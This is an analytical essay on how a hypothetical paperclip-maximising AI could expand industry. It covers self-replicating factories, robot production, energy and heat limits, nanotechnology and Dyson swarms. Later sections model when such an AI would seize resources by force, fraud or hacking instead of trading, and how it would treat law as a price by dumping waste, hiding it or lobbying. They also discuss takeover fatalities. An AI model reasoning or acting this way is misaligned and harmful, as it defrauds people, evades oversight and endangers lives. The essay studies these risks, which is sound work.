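Under this rule, an AI with no deadline would keep expanding industry forever and never make any paperclips. In practice, growth would slow as some resource ran short, and the AI would then have a reason to start making them.

The calculation assumes that the doubling time never changes, new capacity works at once, nothing runs out, and switching from building to clip-making takes no time or resources. It also assumes that the system can make every part of itself, which is the hardest condition to meet. For example, a wire-bending press cannot make another press or the steelworks that supplies its steel.

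### A factory that can copy itself

NASA sponsored a study of this problem in the summer of 1980. Its proceedings, *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, eds., 1982), propose a self-replicating factory on the Moon, which could build a copy of itself from raw materials and energy. Rockets would land a 100-ton "seed" that would dig up and process lunar soil, make parts and assemble a second factory. The target was one year per copy. Engineers on Earth could send improved designs, so the copies need not be identical.

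The study opens with old arguments that no machine could copy itself. One is that machines can only make things simpler than themselves: an assembly line can make a car, but no number of cars can build an assembly line. Another is that a machine would need a description of itself, which would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. The mathematician John von Neumann had answered the second argument with an imaginary machine surrounded by spare parts. It follows instructions on a tape to join the parts it needs into a duplicate. Then it simply copies the tape and gives the copy to the duplicate, so the tape never has to describe itself.

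Von Neumann's machine is supplied with ready-made parts, whereas a lunar factory would have to make its own. Freitas and Gilbreath's volume calls this the problem of closure, meaning whether the system can supply all the materials, parts and assembly techniques it uses. The team proposed to look for gaps, redesign the system to close them, and check the new design for more. Nobody has yet built a factory with full closure.

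A small shortfall in what the factories can make for themselves matters more as their number grows. If a 100-ton seed factory can make 96 per cent of the mass of a copy and must import the remaining 4 tons, perhaps as computer chips and bearings, the imports for one copy are easy to supply. Ten doublings would require about 4,100 tons of imports. If the supplier can send only a fixed amount each year, the number of factories will eventually grow by a fixed amount each year instead of doubling.

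The world economy already makes its own steel, chips, bearings and machine tools, so a paperclip AI on Earth would not need to build a 100-ton system that can make all its own parts. People are the only thing the economy needs but cannot manufacture.

### Factories that cannot run without people

Paperclip machines need people to look after them. Under the work instructions in Advantus' *Manufacture Paper Clips (MEGAFRIC)*, a worker brings the heavy spool of wire on a forklift or similar equipment and winds the wire through pulleys to set the tension. Mines and steelworks also depend on drivers, electricians and fitters. If the AI got rid of these people today, the power would fail and the machines would stop soon afterwards.

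Robots can do some of this work. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) reports that large language models already run robot arms, fly drones and program robot dogs. Binder, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving, adds that training on recordings of people operating machines remotely is giving robots finer control, and that today's systems can fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes. A factory without people would also need its robots to be very reliable. If a robot performed each step of a job correctly 96 per cent of the time, it would fail about once every 25 steps, which would soon stop an unattended line. If it could not recover from mistakes, it would finish a 20-step job only 44 per cent of the time.

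If robots did become good enough, manufacturers would still have to build them. Denain and Rivière (2026), in *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, estimated that the world made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025. Production was doubling every six months, but most buyers wanted robots for research or marketing. The scarcest components are precision reducers, the gears that let a small, fast motor move a heavy limb. The existing supply of reducers would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year if nobody else used any. Cameras, batteries and bearings are plentiful by comparison.

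Denain and Rivière estimated that building a factory also takes time, at least six to nine months in China and two years or more in most Western countries, though an existing car plant can sometimes switch products in six to ten months. If demand for robots jumped at the end of 2027, they judged that production of 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year would be clearly achievable by the end of 2030, and 5 to 10 million plausible. Making 10 million a year would take about 20 car plants of the largest kind, about 40,000 construction workers and between 40,000 and 120,000 operators.

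A robot that works around the clock puts in about as many hours as four full-time employees, so 10 million robots would replace at most 40 million people. Billions of people do physical work. The AI wouldn't need to replace all of them, because many, such as hairdressers and waiters, contribute little to steel production. But it would still depend on human workers for some years. These estimates assume that ordinary managers run the expansion and mostly leave out robots that build robots. A superintelligence might find shortcuts, but it would still have to wait for concrete to set and for suppliers to cut gears.

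### How fast a robot economy could double

Once machines can do all the work, each generation can build the next. Several analyses, including *The Industrial Explosion* (Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar, Forethought, 2025), estimate that the first doublings would take around a year each. *The Industrial Explosion* predicts that physical growth will start later than growth in AI's abilities and be slower. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less, while robot technology may take one to four years to double, and a robot needs longer to build another robot than an AI needs to improve its software.

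Binder made the most detailed estimates, using American government tables that record the purchases about 400 industries make from one another and the equipment and buildings each one holds. These industries depend on one another's products. For example, making steel requires ore, coal, electricity and machinery, and making machinery requires steel. Von Neumann had shown how to calculate the fastest rate at which such a system can grow if it reinvests everything it makes. Binder assumed that robots and computers replaced the human workers and that every other production method stayed as it was in 2017.

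The first part of his technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, gives the main results. If factories run as hard as they would in a national emergency, the economy can grow at a continuous rate of 0.59 a year, and it doubles in

ln 2 / 0.59 ≈ 1.2 years.

If every plant runs 168 hours a week, the rate is 0.95 and the doubling time is about nine months. These figures assume robot bodies that cost $30,000 each, average delays of six months for buildings and one month for equipment, and mines that need twice as much capital as they do now. Robots and computers are a small part of the total, so making them ten times as expensive lengthens the doubling time modestly. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 3* lets the economy change its methods, for example by building cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, and estimates a doubling time of four to eight months.

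A human economy would grow more slowly because people consume much of what they make. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output doubles every 20 months. One reader of *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* objected that growth must stop when people have all they want, and asked who would buy a car every other day. The objection has some force against forecasts of human prosperity, but it doesn't apply to a paperclip maximiser, which can always use another steelworks. The maximiser needs consumer goods only to keep its workers working, so it fits the assumption of full reinvestment better than any real country does.

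These are the highest rates that a suitably arranged economy could sustain. Today's economy produces many services and consumer goods but too few machine tools and too little metal to grow that fast. Binder therefore expects a slow start even if AI could do all human work tomorrow, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and two more to double again. If total capacity followed that pattern and then doubled every year, it would double 16 times in 20 years instead of 20 times. The advantage of building first would fall from 28,000-fold to about 1,700-fold.

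Electricity supply is slow to expand because power stations need a lot of capital and every other industry needs power. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 4* finds that energy production is the tightest bottleneck with current technology. It measures how long each industry's equipment takes to produce enough to replace itself, including indirect inputs. The economy cannot keep growing faster than its slowest essential industry allows. Cheap oil would also run out after the economy had grown severalfold. An AI indifferent to the climate could burn coal instead, while one that needed human workers, or farms to feed them, might have reason to electrify. With today's solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants, Binder estimates that the economy would take closer to two years than one to double.

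Mines account for only about 1 per cent of output, so they matter less than one might expect. Copper is the main concern. Miners have already used much of the best ore, and in an economy ten times the present size the remaining ore would fall towards about 0.1 per cent copper. Below that grade, copper atoms sit inside ordinary minerals, and extracting them may take 100 to 1,000 times as much energy. Aluminium can replace copper in most electrical equipment, though it makes the equipment somewhat bulkier. Gold may be harder to replace in electronics, and another reader calculated that extracting today's output of gold and silver from common rock would cost more than the entire economy.

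Computer chips raise a more serious objection. One critic argued that even enormous spending might not expand the chip industry quickly, because it is so complex and the delays between ordering equipment and using it are so long. *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1* replied that chips make up a small share of the capital, and that an economy can compensate for long delays by starting more factories. It also conceded that the tables might hide a chip bottleneck inside a larger sector. A small share of the capital doesn't rule out a bottleneck, since even a cheap part can stop a whole production line if nothing can replace it. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chips would be much easier to mass-produce than the most advanced ones.

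Many economists expect AI to add far less to growth. Binder mentions a well-known estimate of about 1 per cent of American output over a decade, and criticises it for assuming that AI stays much as it was in 2023. Most of the disagreement is about whether machines will take over all the work, which the tables don't show. If one task in 20 still required a person, Binder argues, output could grow 20-fold before workers ran short, since everyone freed from the other 19 could do that one. A paperclip AI could then double its output a little over four times before its growth depended on how many people it had.

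### How much steel there is

These delays determine how many clips an AI with a deadline can make, but for an AI without one they mostly determine how soon it reaches the next limit, which is iron. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, known reserves amount to 190 billion tonnes of ore, which would last about 76 years at the present rate of mining. If mining doubled every year, reserves would last less than six years, and known resources, a larger category at over 800 billion tonnes, would last about eight. If mining doubled every two years, reserves would last between nine and ten years and resources about 14.

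The reserves contain 88 billion tonnes of iron, enough for about 120 quadrillion clips. Making them would take 48 years at the present ceiling. Faster growth would let the AI reach this total sooner but would not increase it. Near the end, the AI could melt down most of the machines it had built along the way and turn them into clips.

Production could also continue after the ore ran out. Iron has no equivalent of the copper barrier, so the AI could move on to poorer deposits and eventually to ordinary rock, which is about 5 per cent iron. It would have to process at least six times as much rock per tonne of iron as with the poorest ore mined today. Energy would become a problem well before then. Five doublings of steel production would require nearly twice as much energy as humanity now uses for everything.

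Existing methods therefore limit how fast the AI could make paperclips much more than how many it could eventually make. They would hold it back for years while it depended on human workers and waited for power stations, and its industry might never double faster than once every few months. A clip that can hold ten sheets of paper needs about half a gram of steel however it is made, so molecular manufacturing would not get many more clips from a tonne of steel. It might help the AI expand faster and reach iron that mines can't, most of which is in the Earth's core.

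## Production methods that do not yet exist

In his 2003 paper, Bostrom argued that a superintelligence would do research better than any human, and perhaps better than all humans together, so it would quickly develop almost any technology that people can already foresee. He expected molecular manufacturing to lead to very powerful computers, weapons that could probably disarm a nuclear power, and self-copying space probes.

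This argument covers only technologies that physics allows. It also assumes that research depends more on intelligence than on slow experiments. Scientists have argued over both points since the engineer Eric Drexler popularised molecular manufacturing in his book *Engines of Creation* (1986).

### Drexler's nanofactory

*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) summarises a detailed nanofactory design that Drexler published in 1992. The factory would weigh about a kilogram and fit on a desk. It takes in a solution of small organic molecules, and sorting devices select the right ones and orient them. Mills, which work like tiny assembly lines, press the molecules together at chosen points so that they react, building blocks up to a thousandth of a millimetre wide. Robot arms join these blocks into larger ones, and bigger, slower arms join those. After ten stages in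 all, which take about an hour, the factory delivers an object weighing about a kilogram. A factory that could make all of its own parts could therefore copy itself in about an hour.

Small machines are fast because their parts have only a tiny distance to travel. In Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler* (2015), Drexler gives the example of a device that moves molecules at 10 centimetres a second, spaced a nanometre (a billionth of a metre) apart. It could perform

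0.1 m/s ÷ 10⁻⁹ m = 100 million reactions per second.

He had earlier put the error rate at one in a trillion. An average paperclip contains about 8 × 10²¹ atoms, so about 8 billion of them would be out of place at that rate, but the clip would hold paper just as well.

Nanofactories would be poorly suited to making steel clips, because the design suits light elements such as carbon, nitrogen, oxygen and silicon. Drexler suggested that extracting elements from ordinary materials might take five or ten times the theoretical minimum energy. For iron ore, that minimum is about 7 billion joules per tonne of iron, and steelworks already use only about three times that. A maximiser of steel clips would do better to use nanofactories to build diggers, furnaces, robots and solar panels. In theory, a one-kilogram factory that doubled in mass every hour would after two days outweigh about 150 years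 of the world's steel output.

### The argument about chemistry

Richard Smalley, who won the 1996 Nobel Prize in Chemistry, thought such machines were impossible. The summary line of his 2001 Scientific American article, *Of Chemistry, Love and Nanobots*, gives "never" as the simple answer to how soon they will arrive. He pictured a machine that places atoms one at a time. He argued that it would need several fingers to control all the atoms around a reaction, and that there is no room for them. The atom might also stick to a finger instead of going where it should.

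*Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'* (Baum, 2003) includes an exchange of letters between the two men. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed machines with fingers that grip individual atoms. His machines would hold whole molecules and push their reactive ends together, and the other atoms would stay in place because they are already bonded to their neighbours. Enzymes and ribosomes do precise chemistry inside living cells without such fingers.

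Smalley replied that enzymes work only in water and could not make anything containing steel, copper or crystalline silicon. He said that if Drexler's machines were to work without water, Drexler needed to describe a chemistry that nobody knew. Drexler answered that precise positioning would prevent most unwanted reactions, and that if a reaction still gave the wrong product, designers could change the conditions or choose something else to make. In the last letter, Smalley wrote that pushing two molecules together with a robot arm will cause a reaction, "but most of the time it won't be the reaction you want". He expected very few reactions to work reliably.

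Drexler was right about the fingers, since his design had none. Only experiments could settle the length of the list, and in 2003 there were hardly any. The US Congress had asked for a review of molecular self-assembly, and the resulting National Academy of Sciences report, *A Matter of Size* (2006), also examined Drexler's larger idea. It found that his arguments use accepted science but describe tools that nobody can yet build. To make large objects, such a factory would need a very low error rate, very high speed and almost perfect energy efficiency, and according to the report nobody could reliably predict any of these. It compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket, and recommended funding experiments. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* (2015) points out that the report named no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations. Most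 of GiveWell's interviewees found some form of the technology plausible in principle, but they disagreed about which form and how soon.

### The laboratory record

Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle led the first organised attempt to build a nanofactory, a collaboration that began in the early 2000s and hoped to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. It made little progress, and nearly everyone in it worked on theory. In one of their simulations, a tool carried a pair of carbon atoms to a diamond surface and pulled away. A germanium tip left the pair behind only one time in five and a silicon tip never did, although a later, more detailed simulation gave much better results. The tools also tended to fuse when they touched.

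The only experimental group in the collaboration, under the physicist Philip Moriarty at the University of Nottingham, spent about ten months on diamond and obtained a few poor images of its surface. Without good images, nobody could tell whether an experiment had worked. Part of the trouble was the microscope's tip. On silicon, a researcher can restore a damaged tip by pressing it gently into the surface, but diamond is too hard for that. The group switched to silicon and had more success. None of the simulations had predicted this problem, and a superintelligence that planned from simulations alone would probably run into similar ones.

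In 2026 CBN Nano Technologies, an Ottawa company whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle, reported much better results. In *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026) placed pairs of carbon atoms at chosen sites on silicon. An ordinary scanning microscope moves a sharp tip over a flat surface. In this one, tall cage-shaped molecules stand on the surface, each with a pair of carbon atoms on top, and a flat silicon chip hangs above them. Hydrogen covers the chip except at two neighbouring spots where the team has removed it. The team lines up these bare spots with a molecule, switches off the voltage and lowers the chip in tiny steps until the carbon bonds to the silicon. When the team raises the chip, the bond between the carbon and the molecule usually breaks first, leaving the carbon on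 the chip.

This worked in 184 of 197 attempts (93 per cent). The team arranged nine carbon pairs in an X. It also added second pairs on top of the first to make four-carbon chains, and two versions of that step succeeded 84 and 92 per cent of the time.

Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, used the same tool on bare silicon, where it was far less predictable. It delivered its carbon in 107 of 197 attempts and often pulled out a silicon atom instead. The researchers then designed a tool for pulling out silicon. They replaced one germanium atom in the cage with carbon, because calculated bond strengths led them to expect this would help, and shortened the molecule's legs. The new tool removed a silicon atom in all 163 attempts.

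These experiments answer part of Smalley's objection. Pushing molecules together in a vacuum, without enzymes, can produce the desired reaction more than nine times in ten. But the list of such reactions is still short, and the error rate is far above one in a trillion. If each step works 93 per cent of the time, nine steps in a row succeed about half the time, and a hundred less than once in a thousand attempts. Each molecule delivers one pair of atoms and then needs replacing. The carbon work is done at four degrees above absolute zero, and nobody has yet made a moving part this way.

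How much a superintelligence could speed up this work depends on what is slowing it down. The redesigned tool gives some support to Bostrom's view, because a calculation pointed to the right change, but the diamond experiments suggest the opposite, because calculation would not have cleaned the tip. An AI that needed many thousands of experiments would first have to build automated laboratories, relying on ordinary suppliers and human workers.

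### The biological route

Living cells already do some of what Drexler wanted. In *For FAI*, a LessWrong discussion of whether writers on AI risk should mention nanotechnology, one reader pointed out that the bacterium *E. coli* can copy itself in 20 minutes. A single cell weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants kept up that rate, they would outweigh the Earth in 44 hours.

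Grey goo is the usual name for tiny self-copying machines that consume everything around them. One reader quoted a physics professor's remark that "we already have grey goo. It's called bacteria." Bacteria have not consumed the Earth because they run out of food. If cells are as good as such machines can get, the Earth's survival is evidence that grey goo would not destroy it either. A biologist in the discussion added that rock contains almost no energy a cell could live on, so anything that eats rock needs power from elsewhere.

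The argument works well against machines that live off their surroundings, as bacteria do, but less well against machines that someone supplies with electricity. A jet can outrun any bird partly because it burns fuel that birds cannot use, and bacteria have similarly never had electricity from a power station. Evolution would also not have favoured a cell that makes paperclips. Drexler has said that grey goo could not arise by accident because someone would have to design it deliberately, but a paperclip maximiser with a use for such machines would have a reason to design them.

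Cells would be bad at making steel clips, for the reason Smalley gave. They could help with mining, since miners already use bacteria to dissolve copper out of low-grade ore. If a paperclip were defined only by its shape, an AI might grow clips from a material like wood or horn, and it would then need sunlight, water and farmland more than iron.

Biology may also be the best way to reach a nanofactory. Drexler's preferred path begins with a kind of printer, made of biological molecules, that works in water and moves in steps of about a nanometre. It would build stiffer devices, which would build still stiffer ones, and the machines would gradually stop needing water. The physicist Richard Jones, one of GiveWell's interviewees, doubted that soft machines could lead to hard ones in this way. The National Academy of Sciences committee was more hopeful about the early steps. It described a protein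 motor that researchers had fitted with a chemical switch, so that adding zinc stopped the motor and removing the zinc restarted it.

### Does the story need them?

The opening post in *For FAI*, by someone who had worked in materials science, considers self-copying nanomachines less likely than superhuman AI. A story that requires both is less probable than one that requires either alone, and readers who know some physics may stop listening when the nanomachines appear. An AI that was better than people at persuasion, elections and planning could take control without nanomachines. Other readers replied that nanotechnology was only one example of what a superintelligence might invent, and that at least one such invention is more likely than any particular one.

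Whether a paperclip maximiser needs atomically precise manufacturing depends on the version of the story. Yudkowsky's tiny molecular shapes require something like a nanofactory, but the ordinary clips made by Bostrom's factory AI do not. To turn a planet into paperclips, Bostrom's AI needs a production system that can copy itself, but robots, steelworks and solar panels could form such a system without atomic precision.

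With ordinary machinery, the AI's industry might double about once a year, and it would depend on human workers for some of that time. With nanofactories, it might double in hours and need no human workers. Either way, it could eventually make almost the same number of steel clips, since each clip needs the same amount of steel. Nanofactories matter much more to anyone hoping to stop the AI, since they could reduce the time available from years to days.

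### Iron, energy and heat

The Earth weighs about 6 × 10²⁴ kilograms and is about a third iron, which comes to roughly 1.9 × 10²¹ tonnes. The world makes 1.85 × 10⁹ tonnes of steel a year. The ratio is

1.9 × 10²¹ ÷ (1.85 × 10⁹) ≈ 10¹² ≈ 2⁴⁰,

so after 40 doublings the steel industry would use as much iron each year as the planet contains. That much iron would make about 2.6 × 10²⁷ paperclips, some 20 billion times as many as the known reserves of ore. Forty doublings would take 40 years at one a year, and less than two days at one an hour.

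Energy would run short long before that. At today's 20 billion joules per tonne, smelting all the iron would take 3.8 × 10³¹ joules. The Earth receives about 5.5 × 10²⁴ joules of sunlight a year, so smelting would take about seven million years even if the AI used all of that sunlight without loss. This estimate somewhat overstates the difficulty, because most of the iron is in the Earth's core, under 2,900 kilometres of rock, and is already metal that needs no smelting.

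If solar panels covered all the land on Earth and turned a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, they could power the steel industry only until it had doubled about 12 times. The AI could add nuclear power stations or beam energy down from space, but the Earth would then have to radiate away the extra heat.

The Earth absorbs about 1.2 × 10¹⁷ watts of sunlight and radiates the same amount back into space. A hotter planet radiates more, in proportion to the fourth power of its temperature above absolute zero. If industry adds waste heat W to the absorbed sunlight S, the average surface temperature settles at roughly

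288 K × (1 + W/S)^¼,

where 288 K, or 15 °C, is about the present average. Steelmaking now uses about 1.2 × 10¹² watts. The table counts all of its energy as waste heat and ignores feedbacks such as extra water vapour, which would make the planet hotter still.

| Doublings of steel output | Waste heat, compared with absorbed sunlight | Average surface temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 per cent | 16 °C |
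| 14 | 16 per cent | 26 °C |
| 17 | 1.3 times | 80 °C |
| 21 | 20 times | 340 °C |
| 40 | 10 million times | 16,000 °C |

An AI that still needed human workers, or farms to feed them, would have to stop between 10 and 14 doublings. One that ran on machines alone might continue until its electronics failed. At 21 doublings, lead would melt outdoors. Even if the AI kept the Earth's surface at the melting point of lead, smelting the planet's iron would take about 550,000 years.

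In *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy* (2000), Freitas calculated how heat would limit the speed of grey goo, self-replicating machines that consume living matter. He assumed that converting each kilogram of living matter would take about 100 million joules. On that assumption, the machines would need around 20 months to consume all life on Earth if they worked slowly enough to warm the planet by only about 4 °C. Faster machines would give off more heat, which would make them easier to detect.

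Suppose a one-kilogram nanofactory doubles every hour, at the same 100 million joules per kilogram. After about 43 hours, 6 billion tonnes of nanofactories would give off as much heat as the Earth absorbs from the Sun. From then on, their ability to copy themselves in an hour would be of little use, because they would be short of ways to keep cool. Ordinary industry, by contrast, spends its first decade short of labour, power stations and machinery.

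### Beyond the Earth

In space, machines can spread out and radiate heat from a much larger total area. They can also collect sunlight that misses the Earth, which intercepts only about one part in two billion of the Sun's output. With all of that output, 3.8 × 10²⁶ watts, an AI could smelt all of the Earth's iron in about 28 hours.

It would need more energy to take the planet apart. Moving every piece of the Earth far enough away that gravity does not pull it back takes about 2.2 × 10³² joules, or

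2.2 × 10³² J ÷ (3.8 × 10²⁶ W) ≈ 580,000 seconds,

which is about a week of the Sun's output. Dividing that energy among all the clips gives about 86,000 joules each, nearly six times what it takes to make the steel from ore. The AI would have good reason to pay this, because it could not reach the core's iron otherwise.

The AI could not do the work in a week, however, because some of the energy would heat the ground. Even if only 1 per cent of it did, and the AI let the surface reach the melting point of lead, the work would take more than 30,000 years. The AI could go faster by building enormous radiators, or by letting the surface melt and working from above.

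To collect the Sun's output, the AI would need a Dyson swarm, a vast number of solar collectors orbiting the Sun. Armstrong and Sandberg (2013), in *Eternity in six hours*, argue that humanity could probably build one, given better automation. Their plan is to dismantle Mercury. Electromagnetic launchers throw material off the planet, machines in space turn it into collectors, and the collectors send back power for more digging. Each round of collectors provides the power to build a larger one, and Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that the whole planet would be gone in 31 years and 85 days.

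*Disassembling Mercury at High Temperature*, a blog essay about the plan, calls this exploratory engineering, the study of machines that physics might allow but nobody can yet build. Heat is also a problem. Lifting all of Mercury's mass out of the planet's gravity takes about 1.8 × 10³⁰ joules, an average of 1.8 × 10²¹ watts over those 31 years. If a tenth of that power became heat at the surface, the ground would reach about 2,300 °C, well above the melting point of steel. The mining machines would have to waste very little energy, or the schedule would have to be much longer.

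Once the swarm was complete, the AI would have far more energy than it could use on the Earth's iron, and would run short of iron. The Sun contains more than a thousand times as much iron as the Earth, but lifting a kilogram from the Sun's surface takes about 5,000 times as much energy as removing an average kilogram of the Earth, and only about one kilogram in 800 would be iron. Planets around other stars would be much easier to take apart than the Sun.

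Armstrong and Sandberg calculate that about six hours of the Sun's output would be enough to launch probes towards every galaxy that a probe can still reach. Their plan uses fixed launchers, because a rocket wastes most of its energy carrying its own fuel. On arrival, a probe would have to slow down, find a planet to dismantle and build another swarm, which could then send probes to the other stars in that galaxy.

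Their paper is mainly about the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why we see no sign of alien life if it is as common as some assumptions imply. If spreading between galaxies is this easy, civilisations in millions of other galaxies, or any paperclip maximisers they built, have had time to reach ours. None seems to have done so. Perhaps very few civilisations ever become capable of the journey, or perhaps it is harder than they calculated.

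The final limit on the AI's growth would be distance. Its probes cannot travel faster than light, so the volume they have reached grows at most with the cube of time, and each doubling takes longer than the one before. An AI that had filled a sphere 1,000 light years in radius would need to expand another 260 light years in every direction to double the volume, which would take at least 260 years. The expansion of the universe also carries the most distant galaxies away too fast for any probe to reach them.

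Once an AI with no deadline has spread across a sphere 1,000 light years in radius, the probes at the edge build with whatever they find there. Extra steelworks near the centre would not help them, so the AI has a reason to start making paperclips with the machines at the centre.

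## Whether it would trade, obey the law or take what it needs

Nearly everything the AI needs in its early years, such as ore, steelworks, power stations and land for solar panels, belongs to somebody. It could buy them or take them by force, fraud or hacking. It values only paperclips, so it will choose whichever option it expects to produce more of them.

### When taking pays better than buying

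Suppose that the resources people hold would make S clips. An attempt to seize them succeeds with probability p and costs c either way. If it fails, the AI also loses L, because people shut down the plants it already has. Peaceful trade would bring it a share t of S. The AI should seize the resources only if

pS − (1 − p)L − c > tS,

or, after rearranging,

p > (tS + L + c)/(S + L).

Counting in trillions of clips, let S be 100, L 50, c 5 and t 0.3. The threshold is then 85/150, or about 0.57, so an AI with an even chance of success goes on buying its wire. Changing one assumption at a time gives these thresholds:

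| Change | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|
| None | 57 per cent |
| The attempt costs nothing | 53 per cent |
| Hidden backups cut the loss from failure to 10 | 41 per cent |
| Trade brings only 5 per cent of the resources | 40 per cent |
| Trade brings 60 per cent | 77 per cent |
| Fighting destroys half of what the AI wants | 85 per cent |

As the AI grows stronger, p rises and c falls, and both changes favour seizure. The other terms could move either way. An AI with copies of itself in many countries loses less when one plot fails, but an AI that owns half the world's steelworks has more to lose. Its share from trade may grow as it gets better at bargaining, or shrink once it has bought everything people are willing to sell.

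An AI whose chances of success are improving may do best to wait, as in the off-switch calculation. Here, its profits from trade would buy the factories and computers that improve those chances.

### The law as a price

A paperclip maximiser cares about the penalties for breaking the law, but not about the law itself. Suppose that disposing safely of the acid from its plating line would reduce its output by 300,000 clips a year. Dumping the acid in a river carries a 10 per cent chance of a fine that would reduce output by 2 million clips. The expected loss from dumping is 200,000 clips, so the AI dumps the acid. If inspectors double their visits and this doubles the chance of a fine, the expected loss rises to 400,000 clips and the AI disposes of the acid safely.

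Regulators could control a weak AI fairly well with frequent inspections and large fines, as long as it owned something they could take. They would have more trouble with an AI that could hide its waste, hire better lawyers than theirs or fund the campaigns of friendlier legislators.

An AI that obeyed every law could still be dangerous. If it could earn more from a field than any farmer could, it might outbid farmers for land and households for electricity, which could make food unaffordable. Whether people could keep up with the higher prices would depend on what the AI paid for their work.

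### Comparative advantage

Comparative advantage gives economists a reason to expect that it would pay something. *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Salib and Goldstein, 2026) illustrates the principle with Alice, a tax lawyer who bills $1,000 an hour, and Betty, an accountant. Betty needs an hour to prepare Alice's tax return and charges $300. Alice could do it in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of billable time, so she hires Betty. Betty is slower but has a comparative advantage in tax returns, meaning that she gives up less by doing them. The economist Noah Smith has argued that people could keep well-paid work for the same reason even if AIs surpassed them at everything.

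Salib and Goldstein, a law professor and a philosopher, apply this to an AI much like the paperclip maximiser, which wants only to discover prime numbers. The AI could maintain its servers better than any technician, but if it is short of computer chips, every chip it uses to control a repair robot is one it can't use to search for primes. It then does better to hire people, who don't need those chips to live, and pay them with something it can produce easily, such as vaccine designs.

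If the AI is short of energy instead, the argument fails, because people use energy too. Feeding one person takes roughly 2,000 square metres of cropland. Solar panels on that land, turning a fifth of the sunlight into electricity, would generate about 4 billion joules a day, enough to make the steel for 267,000 clips, or about ten times the small factory's daily output. Leaving aside the cost of the panels, an AI short of energy gains from keeping a worker alive only if the worker adds more than 267,000 clips a day. An electrician would add far more than that if a steelworks would stop without one, but less if a robot could do the job.

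A paperclip maximiser is more likely than most AIs to compete with its workers for energy, since Binder's tables point to energy as the tightest limit on fast industrial growth. Salib and Goldstein suggest that a very capable AI might remove this limit by building fusion reactors. But their waste heat would eventually make the Earth too hot for farming, so the AI and its workers would still be competing for the right to give off heat.

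Comparative advantage shows that two parties can both gain from trade if both go on existing, but not that the stronger one gains more from trade than from taking the other's land. In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* (2024), an essay on MIRI's site, Yudkowsky points out that the principle did not keep horses from being sent to glue factories once there were cars, because their work no longer always covered the cost of their hay. It also did not stop European settlers from taking Native Americans' land.

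### What it would cost to spare the Earth

Yudkowsky wrote the essay to rebut a more hopeful argument, that superintelligences would have no use for the Earth because the solar system is so large. The Earth receives about 4.5 parts in 10 billion of the Sun's light. The same fraction of the $170 billion that the French businessman Bernard Arnault owned at the time is about $77, and Arnault does not give $77 to everyone who would like it. Someone could sell him a biscuit for $77 only if he wanted it that much and could not buy one for less elsewhere.

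A paperclip maximiser would judge the Earth by the number of clips it could yield, not by its fraction of the available resources. The sunlight that reaches the Earth could power the production of more than 11 trillion clips a second, if the AI had the ore. Iron would matter even more to an AI that made steel clips. The Earth receives only a tiny part of the Sun's light, but it contains about half of the iron in the four rocky planets, enough for 2.6 × 10²⁷ clips, so this AI would have a particular reason to take the Earth apart.

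Ryan Greenblatt largely agrees with Yudkowsky about how much an AI would give up by preserving the Earth, but draws a more hopeful conclusion. His essay *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover*, published by the AI safety research group Redwood Research, estimates that preserving the Earth would probably take less than a billionth of an AI's resources. It estimates that keeping people alive without preserving the Earth would take even less, and would probably delay the AI's expansion by less than a month. An AI with even a very slight wish to keep people alive might therefore stop its industry from killing them.

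That wish might not protect much else. Greenblatt notes that the AI could boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. He also thinks such slight concern would do little to reduce deaths from other causes in a takeover. In *John Clark Levin's Shortform* on LessWrong, Levin objects that people would fight back rather than wait for industry to kill them by accident. He expects either relatively few deaths or extinction. If he is right, an AI's mild goodwill might matter less than whether it had to win a war.

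How far an AI's slight concern for people protects them also depends on the form it takes. If an AI wanted paperclips but also valued each living person as much as a trillion clips, it would be willing to use up to 730,000 tonnes of steel to shelter each person. But sparing the planet would mean giving up 2.6 × 10²⁷ clips, or more than 300 quadrillion for every person alive, so it would build the shelters and dismantle the Earth. An AI that set aside a billionth of everything it owned for people, whatever else it could do with those resources, might leave them the planet.

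Greenblatt's argument gives some hope about AIs with mixed or untidy goals, which may be more realistic. But the pure maximiser assigns people no value, so it would not set aside even a billionth of its resources for their sake.

### Contract rights for AIs

Even if the AI won't spare people out of kindness, people might be able to make peace serve the AI's goal better than war. Salib and Goldstein propose giving capable AIs the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages. Corporations already have these rights, for reasons other than concern for their feelings.

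Salib and Goldstein start from present law, under which an AI is its owner's property. The owner may delete it at any time, so the AI has a reason to strike first, and the owner, knowing this, has a reason to do the same. They model this as a prisoner's dilemma with illustrative payoffs. If each side leaves the other alone, each gets 3,000. If only one attacks, the attacker gets 5,000 and the victim nothing. If both attack, each gets 1,000. Each side does better by attacking, whatever the other does, so both attack and both end up worse off than if neither had.

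Threatening the AI with punishment changes little, because it already expects deletion. A promise not to delete it is hard to believe, since people would benefit from breaking the promise later. A peace treaty wouldn't solve the problem either, because if one side broke it and won, no court would be left to enforce it.

Small contracts are different, because courts can enforce them. An AI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then make another similar trade. If each exchange is worth 3 to each side, 1,667 exchanges are worth 5,001, slightly more than a successful attack. Both sides then do best by continuing to trade, if each expects the other to. Mutual attack is still possible if they don't trust each other, so Salib and Goldstein recommend granting the rights early to show that people mean to cooperate.

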